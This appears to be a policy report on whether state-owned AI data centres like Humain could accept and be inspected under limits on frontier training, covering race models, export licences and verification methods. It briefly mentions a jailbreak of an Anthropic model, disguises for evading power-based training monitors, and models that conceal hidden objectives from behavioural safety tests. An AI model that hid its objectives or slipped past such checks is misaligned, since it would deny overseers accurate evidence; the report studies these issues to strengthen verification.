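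The effect of extra teams is easiest to calculate when nobody knows how capable anyone is, even themselves. With *n* teams, each then chooses

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

again up to 1. If *μ* is 1.5 and *e* is 1, the risk of disaster is 25% with two teams, 50% with three and 70% with five. An extra team doesn't always make things worse, however. If the teams know their own capability and hardly mind who wins, the best of three may be strong enough to be more careful than the best of two would have been.

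*Racing to the precipice* also finds that information about capability can increase the danger. With two teams and the same values of *μ* and *e*, the average risk is 25% when neither team knows anything about capability and 50% when each knows only its own. Weaker teams that know their own capability cut corners to keep up, and even the strongest possible team is no more careful than it would be without that knowledge. When both teams know both capabilities, the risk is about 52%. Governments that published their chip counts without agreeing on any limits might therefore make a race slightly worse.

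This model exaggerates the danger in some respects. It has a single race with one winner, in which safety always slows a team down. In practice, developers release new models every few months, and a developer whose models cause accidents can lose customers. The teams in the model also can't make agreements with one another.

Most state-owned companies are too far behind to put this kind of pressure on anyone. In the two-team example, B has no influence on A's safety once B trails by 0.6. A trailing state would also give up little by accepting a limit that applied only to frontier models, since it has no immediate prospect of training one.

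But a state-owned company that trails as a developer can still make the race more dangerous by renting out chips. If it rents them to the second-placed developer, it may help that developer catch up with the leader. In the example, narrowing A's lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the risk from 50% to 83%. A limit on frontier training would also reduce the company's rental income.

A trailing state also has to consider how long the limit will last. A permanent ban on training runs above a certain size would barely affect it today but could prevent it from ever catching up. It might object to this more strongly than a leading state that had already trained its largest models. A rule that allowed larger models once they passed agreed safety tests would be easier for it to accept, if it could afford the tests and trusted whoever ran them.

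### Being cut off from foreign models

On 12 June 2026, the US government gave other countries a good reason to want their own models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

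Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. It objected that this order had not followed one.

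LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted that American export controls had for years focused on chips and tools, not on foreign access to AI itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the order a reversal. The order made no exception for allies, so it treated a ministry in London that used Fable 5 the same as one in Riyadh.

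The episode also weakens the argument that owners can act faster than regulators. The US government stopped two of Anthropic's best models in a single evening without owning the company. Export-control law gave the government the kind of power a state shareholder has. Anthropic was still free to object in public, which the chief executive of a state-owned company might hesitate to do.

A state-owned data centre would not, on its own, have protected anyone from the suspension. Anthropic controls access to its models, so a government with its own chips would still have needed another model to run on them. It would also have needed more American chips eventually. The government most needed a reserve, such as a downloaded open model, a data centre to run it in and staff who knew how to use it. A reserve doesn't require frontier training, so a government could build one and still accept a limit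 on such training.

Some governments will want more than a reserve. An open model a few months behind the best may be good enough for drafting letters but not for defending a power grid against attackers who have the best. The order may also have made governments more suspicious of safety agreements. A cut-off for safety reasons looks the same to a foreign customer as one for political reasons, especially when the letter gives no details. A government might worry that a US-led safety agreement would give Washington another excuse to withhold models.

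There is little evidence that this has happened. Saudi Arabia launched Humain a year before the suspension, so the suspension can't be why the company was created. The UAE endorsed the call for mandatory testing three months after the suspension, so it evidently didn't turn against safety rules in general. An agreement could ease the fear of being cut off if suppliers promised to give notice, explain their reasons and allow an appeal before suspending a country's access. How much the promise eased that fear would depend on the supplier's record of keeping it.

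### When an owner state gains by accepting a limit

We can put these considerations into a simple inequality. The earlier one, C < B + p × L, was about whether a government would keep to rules that it had already accepted. For the decision to accept a limit in the first place, let R be the value of the risk that the government avoids by accepting, and A the value of the access to chips or models that it gains. Let q be the chance that suppliers honour their promise of access. On the other side, let Y be the income it gives up, and K the value of the lead it gives up or, for a trailing state, of its hope of catching up. A government that weighs only these things gains by accepting when

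R + q × A > Y + K

The numbers below are illustrative and in billions of dollars a year. In this example, an AI disaster would cost each country $1 trillion. If a leading state accepts the limit alone, the yearly chance of disaster falls by 0.1 percentage points, which makes R $1 billion. If its main rival will join only when it does, the chance falls by 0.4 points when they both accept. If a trailing state accepts, the chance falls by only 0.02 points. Where suppliers offer the trailing state access, that access is worth $3 billion, and there is a 70% chance that the suppliers keep their word.

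| | Leader, rival stays out | Leader, rival joins | Trailing state, access offered | Trailing state, no access offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk avoided (R) | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected access (q × A) | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Income forgone (Y) | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead forgone (K) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain | −7 | +1 | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Gains by accepting? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The leader's choice depends mainly on its rival. If both accept the limit, the leader keeps its lead, and each avoids the danger the other would have created. This works only if each can tell that the other is complying. Otherwise the leader has to assume that its rival may be racing in secret, and K goes back up.

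A trailing state, by contrast, benefits from the leaders' restraint whether or not it signs, so avoiding risk gives it little reason to sign. In the table, only the offer of access makes signing worthwhile. If the state saw only a 40% chance that suppliers would keep their word, the expected value of access would fall to $1.2 billion, and refusing would be slightly better for it.

State ownership affects the result mainly through Y, because the owner bears nearly all of its company's losses. With access on offer, the trailing state in the table would no longer gain from accepting the limit if it lost more than $1.3 billion a year in income. Suppose a limit on training cost Humain a tenth of its rental income, at the assumed $2 per chip per hour. Humain would lose about $26 million a year on the 15,000 chips intended for its American client, but almost $1.6 billion a year on the 900,000 chips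 it could run with 3 GW, which would be enough to make the government refuse.

A government in Saudi Arabia's position would therefore lose less by accepting a limit before it builds most of its data centres than afterwards. But other governments have less reason to offer it valuable access while those data centres are only planned.

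## How inspectors could check a state-owned data centre

A leading state gains from limiting its AI training only if it can tell that its rival is doing the same. If the rival's government owns the data centres, it can both order a breach and help hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out how inspectors might deal with such a government, one willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. It gives inspectors three goals: locate the AI chips, verify that known chips are not doing a large training run, and verify that a reported safety evaluation is authentic.

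Humain's planned first block of about 6,000 chips is a convenient test case. Suppose Saudi Arabia had joined an agreement that banned using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model without international approval, and banned deploying any large model that had not passed an agreed safety evaluation. No such agreement exists, so the inspection described here is hypothetical, but researchers have tested or at least studied its methods.

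### Finding and counting the chips

The government first declares where its data centres are, who owns them and which chips they hold, with an identifier for each chip. Inspectors then look for evidence from outside the government. Nvidia's sales records are a good start, because every chip the company shipped to Saudi Arabia should appear in the declaration or in papers showing that it was resold or scrapped.

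Satellite images help with large sites because they show construction and power lines. But the images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, according to Scher and Thiergart.

Electricity use gives another rough check. Humain's plan allows 14 MW for the first block. If the site drew 20 MW, the declared chips would not account for 6 MW, enough to power about 2,600 more chips.

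Inspectors then go in and count. They can check a random sample of the identifiers instead of all 6,000. If a share *m* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them, the chance that they notice is about

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of a data centre's chips are missing, inspectors who check for 60 chosen at random have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. They would need to check for about 300 to have the same chance if only 1% were missing. Cameras and guarded exits would make it hard to move chips between visits.

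In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that countries with enough political will could set up a chip register and inspections of this kind within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection "currently deployable", though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing framework whose top level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework describes that level as not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore count Humain's chips today, but they could not be confident of catching a government determined to deceive them.

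Undeclared sites are the harder problem, because inspectors cannot sample chips in a building they do not know about. Scher and Thiergart preferred to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Tracking would work better for future chips than for the millions that manufacturers sold before anyone kept a register.

Small sites are also a concern, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. The report gives 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could contribute to a large run. An agreement that exempted sites of that size would come close to exempting Humain's first block.

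### How long a forbidden training run would take

Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can estimate how quickly the operator could break the training rule:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Suppose that Humain's chips are Nvidia B300s and that each can do roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they would sustain

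6,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

At that rate, the chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 21 days and 10²⁶ in about 214 days. The chip count and speed are approximate, and a developer could train faster by using less precise arithmetic.

The table applies the same assumptions to Humain's larger plans. The last column compares 10²⁵ operations with the total number the chips could perform in a year.

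| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ as a share of a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (first block) | 21 days | 214 days | 5.9% |
| 27,000 (whole October plan) | 5 days | 48 days | 1.3% |
| 900,000 (3 GW target) | 3.4 hours | 34 hours | 0.04% |

The times in the bottom row are theoretical minimums, because no developer could use 900,000 chips efficiently on such a short run. Even so, inspectors who visited the first block once a month could miss an entire 10²⁵ run. If they came every three weeks, they would arrive during the run, but the operator might pause it for the day.

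Instruments that record continuously between visits are more useful than extra visits. If inspectors collected the recordings every week, they would have two or three chances to notice a 10²⁵ FLOP training run before it finished. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, collecting them once a month would be enough. It is much better to catch a run before it ends, because the operator can copy a finished model to another site within hours.

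An operator could also use only some of its chips for the forbidden run. With a tenth of the first block, it would need 214 days to reach 10²⁵, which would give inspectors more time but make the run much harder to detect. To rule out such a run over a year, they would have to account for about 94% of the block's work. At 3 GW they would have to account for 99.96%, and comparing power bills would be far too imprecise for that. The agreement would be easier to check, and easier for the Saudi government to accept, before Humain builds most of its planned data centres.

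### Checking what the chips are doing

Much of this work can be done as bookkeeping, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, inspectors verify the entries, and both sides compare the verified total with what the chips could have done. In a year, the first block could do about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors had verified 1.65 × 10²⁶ of them, the remaining 5 × 10²⁴ or so would be too few for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

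Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. An operator could overstate the repeated calculations to hide other work.

Inspectors could verify an entry by repeating part of the job. The operator would hand over saved copies of the model, the training data and the settings, and inspectors would rerun short stretches on a separate set of computers to check whether the results matched. The owner would have to trust the security of those computers, which would hold some of its most valuable secrets. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take one to five years to develop.

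Another option is to limit what the chips can do, so that inspectors need to know less about how the chips are used. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, but a finished model can answer questions in text on a much smaller group. Inspectors could divide the first block into 47 groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and only slow links between groups. On the same assumptions as before, a single group would need almost three years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

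Scher and Thiergart thought countries could introduce such limits within a year using existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The slow links would obstruct some permitted uses, such as running models that handle video, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limits. The limits would suit a company that rents out chips for running finished models, but a tenant that wanted to train models would probably go elsewhere.

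Inspectors could also read the code. That needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often make up for immature tools. But this is the access that a government guarding its own AI project would be least willing to grant.

All these checks are designed to detect training, but a state-owned company can do harm without training a model. Running an openly published model that someone has modified to stop it refusing harmful requests would look like ordinary permitted work. Scher and Thiergart suggest controlling the use of a dangerous model by keeping its parameters inside one closely monitored data centre, but that is impossible once anyone can download them.

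### Reading the work from the power supply

In 2026, several researchers tested whether inspectors could recognise AI training from the electricity that chips draw. Such evidence would not depend on the operator's software.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of task. Their software sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training is recognisable mainly by the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters.

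They also tried four ways of disguising training, and tested the detector on each one after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of attempts with three of the disguises. It caught only 48% to 88% with the fourth, depending on the model, but an additional test raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a 21-day run on Humain's first block would have taken about 30 to 70 days.

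Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that needed no examples of cheating. He recorded the work that the operator had declared, and the detector flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of training, including disguised training. When he ran it continuously, it found all 188 hidden episodes that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

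The monitor relies on the original recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. They could also test the monitor later with work they knew to be training, although this would not expose every corrupted recording.

False alarms could become a problem at a larger scale. At one every 8.8 hours for each chip, 6,000 chips would produce more than 16,000 a day, though that estimate is weak because it is based on a single alarm. A big training run should set off thousands of monitors together, while false alarms should be scattered, but a test on one chip can't show how well inspectors could tell them apart this way. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million parameters, about 3,000 times smaller than one with 500 billion.

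A single power meter for the whole site would be much easier to install than 6,000 probes. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communication, which uses less power. This gives the site's power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations.

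Only one of the eight disguises tested could evade the method. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model, which would stretch Humain's 21 days to between 41 and 79. However, all the power data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

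Scher and Thiergart wanted checks that would make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. In these studies, hiding the run made it take at most about four times as long, a delay that a rich government could easily absorb. The meters would be useful because they might detect the run, not because they would make it too slow.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

The inspection ends with the safety evaluation. If Humain or its tenant reports that a model passed, inspectors need to check that customers are using the same model. They can do this without seeing either copy by comparing hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes its hash, so if the hash from the evaluation matches the hash of the running copy, the two models are the same.

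The comparison is useless if the operator can fake the second hash. Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which runs an agreed program in a protected part of the hardware and signs the result with a secret key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has used this feature to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

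That pilot involved willing partners. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design its version of the feature to withstand advanced physical attacks. A government that owns the building can keep attempting such attacks for as long as it likes. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a reliable version of the hash comparison was one to four years away.

Developers also often adjust a model after outside testers have finished, and even a harmless adjustment would change the hash. A secure record of every change could show that the released model differed only slightly from the tested one. Until such tools are ready, inspectors could watch the evaluation in person, or ask the public model the same questions later and compare the answers. But a perfect match would not rule out a second, untested model running elsewhere on the site.

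### What a passed test can establish

Even a genuine evaluation may not support the conclusions that governments draw from it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. It argues that such frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape control. The usual tests only observe what the model does, so a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

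Suppose that 10% of models of a certain kind have a hidden objective and that models without one always pass the inspectors' tests. If every model with a hidden objective can conceal it, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of having one. If the tests catch half of the models with hidden objectives, that chance falls to about 5%. Testing is therefore useful as long as some models fail to conceal their objectives, but repeating the same test will not expose a model that can reliably pass it.

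Seth and Sankarapu partly answer the objection by accepting that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased against a particular group or has a particular ability. Inspectors learn something definite when a test shows that a model can help with a cyberattack, but they learn less when it finds no such ability, because a better tester might have drawn it out.

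Some researchers propose supplementing the tests with evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap left by the tests. Inspectors would also need access to the model's parameters and internal activity, which a state owner has strong reasons to protect.

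An agreement could avoid some of these difficulties by capping something inspectors can measure more directly, such as training compute. Choosing the right cap would then be hard, because the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

### Six layers of checks

No single method covers the whole inspection, so Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle check everything from hidden sites to false evaluations, so if one failed, the others would still work. Their report, a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

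| Layer | What it would show | What it could reveal of the owner's secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Ideally only whether it complied; potentially everything on the chip if the security fails | The features exist, but their use for full inspections is only proposed |
| Network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips | Whether the data fit the declared work | Parts of the model, its code and its users' data | Proposed |
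| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether chips are training and how hard they are working | Patterns of activity; follow-up checks also need the model and code | Tested on single chips, simulated for whole sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that staff know about, including hidden sites | Anything staff disclose beyond the agreed subjects | In use in other fields, proposed for AI agreements |
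| Interviews with staff | Lies and contradictions in what staff say | Anything staff let slip | In use in other fields, proposed for AI agreements |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Whatever a foreign agency can find, without the owner's consent | Exists, but its effectiveness here is unclear |

Features built into chips would give the most detailed picture, but they have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

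Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone. The most thorough network taps would still require changes to the hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that monitors only the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a recent plan for verifying frontier training still listed taps that can keep up with a network's full speed as an unsolved problem.

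The owner will also worry that a foreign device might spy on the site or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. They also propose that inspectors supply and guard the computers that analyse the data, while the owner controls what leaves the room. The inspectors could then trust the result, and the owner could ensure that nothing else got out.

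The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. A large AI project needs many staff, and any of them might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. But a government might confine a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and it will need fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Six layers of checks do not help much if they all share the same weakness. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false job records but only 30% of hidden sites. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site, so inspectors would have about a 30% chance of catching it.

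The system also has a minimum scale. Baker and colleagues designed it for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A 10²⁶ run on Humain's first block would be large enough, but a three-week 10²⁵ run might be too small for the less precise methods.

### How state ownership changes the inspection

A state-owned company is likely to put its chips in a few large sites, so inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit and fewer places to install meters. As owner, the state can open all the sites with one decision and require tenants to accept inspection in their leases. However, a private company with the same few sites would be just as easy to inspect. Scher and Thiergart point out that the benefit of concentration comes mainly from where the chips are rather than who owns them.

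Central records also help, as long as they are accurate. One company can list every chip, tenant and power connection, while inspectors of a private market might have to collect that information from dozens of firms. But the same government may own the data centre, the customs service and the electricity supplier, in which case matching figures from all three effectively come from a single source. Records from Nvidia, foreign lenders and foreign tenants are more valuable because the Saudi government does not write them.

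If the armed forces rent even one hall of a data centre, the government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into the building. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from other kinds of computing. This would protect inspections of the civilian site, but inspectors still would not know what the military chips were doing. With a tenth of the chips in Humain's 3 GW plan, the armed forces could in theory perform 10²⁵ operations in a day and a half. Exempting military chips from inspection would therefore defeat much of the purpose of monitoring the rest.

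A government can also make it illegal to answer inspectors' questions. It might classify floor plans, staff lists or power data as state secrets, as governments often do with defence sites. A government can restrict disclosure quickly, as Putin did by decree a week into the European Commission's Gazprom case. An agreement would need to list the information inspectors can demand, and the government would have to change its secrecy laws before the first visit.

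Protecting staff who report breaches may be the greatest difficulty. An engineer who reports a breach at a private company risks losing their job, but at a state-owned company in an authoritarian country, the engineer and their relatives might go to prison. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer cannot quietly cut off contact. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarantees of asylum and interviews in neutral places. These would help employees who could leave with their families, but many could not.

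This fear could weaken several layers of verification at once. If whistleblowing, interviews and foreign intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a breach, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. If a single security service watched everyone who knew about the breach, all three might succeed or fail together, and the chance of exposure could be as low as 50%. In such a country, inspectors should rely more on physical evidence and less on people.

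Humain's dependence on foreign companies partly makes up for this. Nvidia's engineers and the staff of Humain's American client can speak from outside Saudi Arabia, although they may know nothing about halls reserved for the government. Humain's foreign tenants might also welcome inspections that reassured their own governments.

A state owner would also find it harder to explain a refusal of access. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. A government can blame a private operator for refusing, but the Saudi government would have little excuse if Humain refused, because the crown prince chairs its board.

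## What chip-exporting countries can require of buyers

An owner state would have a stronger reason to admit inspectors if refusing them also meant losing its next delivery of chips. Humain's suppliers are American and need their government's permission to sell it advanced chips. The US government already attaches security conditions to that permission and could add safety conditions.

### Why most buyers need American permission

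Only a few companies can produce advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. American export law covers the chips even if they never enter the United States, because it extends to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Buyers also have little choice of supplier. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test* (2026) noted that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training.

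The Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, but they sell equipment to chip factories, not to data centres, so they have little direct influence over a buyer in Riyadh. The United States, which does have that influence, did not sign.

### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. Until recently, American companies needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added five more countries in November 2026. The seller normally applies, naming the chips, the buyer and the intended users. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. BIS then refuses it, approves it, or approves it with conditions on how the buyer guards the chips, who may use them and what the buyer must report. American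 officials can later visit the buyer to check whether the chips are still there.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the deal. BIS can also revoke the licence or put the buyer on its Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from most American technology. A state-owned company probably has more to fear from the blacklist than from a fine, because American courts would struggle to collect a fine in Riyadh.

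### The approvals for Humain and G42

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that in October 2025 Nvidia could ship chips to the UAE only for data centres that American companies ran, and that G42 would get none. A month later, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. KFGO, relaying Reuters, valued that many chips at about $1 billion.

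The Edge Singapore reported that the ceiling applies to computing power, so a more powerful chip uses up more of it. Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia involves only 27,000 chips, but most are from a newer generation, and the plan may need further approval. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 35,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than four days.

The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the department didn't list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising them as part of a clearer roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf. G42 calls its arrangements the Regulated Technology Environment and describes them as a compliance framework that it pioneered and the US government approved. The UAE runs its safeguards under joint oversight with the United States, according to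 Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026).

Neither the detailed rules nor the full texts of the US AI partnership agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE appear to be public. They could contain a safety clause, but no official description of the approvals mentions one.

In July 2026, the United States dropped most licence requirements for the UAE. G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to ask BIS for an advisory opinion. EnterpriseAM noted that the rule does not define an American company. June Park, a political economist it interviewed, expected Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring G42.

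Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to confirm that BIS had approved the recipient and every end user, and to continue their usual checks on sanctions and end use. But while the exemption lasts, BIS issues no individual licences to G42's suppliers, so it has no obvious place to add a safety condition. Humain did not get this exemption.

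### Which export terms could also serve safety

Much like the San Francisco Declaration, export controls aim to keep chips and computing away from rivals. A safety agreement would have to limit what anyone does with the chips, including allies. A rule on remote access that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026 shows the difference. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

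Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cited an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

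The rule quickly affected companies that rent chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

| Known term | What it is for now | How a safety agreement could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved end users in the UAE | Keeping chips from unknown companies | As a first list of operators and tenants to inspect |
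| Customer checks | Finding Chinese owners behind a tenant | To find out who is behind a large training run |
| Computing threshold | Stopping large rentals to rivals | To decide which tenants need a safety evaluation |
| New approval after a change of use | Stopping an operator from switching to Chinese tenants | To require approval before an operator starts training large models |
| Data-centre security | Preventing theft of chips and technology | To protect the parameters of models as well |
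| Reports to the US government | Showing that buyers follow the export terms | To report training runs and incidents, if governments added them |
| Location or inventory checks | Catching smugglers | To confirm how many chips inspectors must account for |

The computing threshold would be especially useful. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a tenant below the threshold could hardly finish such a run within a year. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power at linked data centres. Counting linked sites together would also help inspectors detect a training run that a developer had split between small sites.

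The November rule also gives data centres a strong reason to answer questions about their customers. If one refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A safety rule could work the same way, with no chips going to an operator that lacks evidence of testing. The control on changes of use applies even to chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

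Some host governments are starting to collect information that inspectors could use. The Vanguard USA reported that data centres in Malaysia would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

However, none of the published terms limits the size of a training run, requires a safety evaluation or obliges anyone to report an escaped model. A Saudi ministry could train an untested frontier model on Humain's chips without breaking any of these terms. In 2025, BIS created an export-control category for the parameters of advanced models, but it never enforced the category, and the November rule removed it.

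### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check can use a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends a request to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can reply for it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 km away. If the server were in Riyadh and the chip in Beijing, about 6,600 km away, the reply would take at least 66 milliseconds. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

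The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some check of this kind. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Commerce Department would have to make exporters equip advanced chips with location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of early December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. He spoke before the leaders' agreement became public, so the odds are probably better now.

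Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet them. The representatives never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia later gave Foster's account some support by announcing that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland reported can track chips' locations for US government audits.

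The Act might not lead to signals from every chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department settle for periodic audits and give it up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objected that an operator could move chips before an audit it knew about. The objection is sound, since periodic audits need not be unannounced.

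The main benefit for a safety agreement would be an up-to-date count of chips. If all 6,000 chips in Humain's first block responded from Riyadh every day, inspectors would know that none had moved to a hidden site. They would still need to find out what the chips were doing.

A location check also could not switch a chip off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reported that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting.

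### Selling chips in return for inspections

The United States could offer chips in return for safety inspections. BIS would approve deliveries in batches, and the buyer would receive each batch only after inspectors had counted the previous one, installed meters and confirmed that any large model had passed its evaluation. At 35,000 chips a batch, Humain would need 26 batches to reach the 900,000 chips it could run with 3 GW, so BIS would have many chances to withhold a delivery.

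The Gulf governments want the chips badly enough to accept some conditions. Khaleej Times reported that the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. G42 already accepts American conditions on security, so it could hardly object to foreign checks in principle. Access to chips may also be the main benefit a trailing state like Saudi Arabia would get from accepting a limit.

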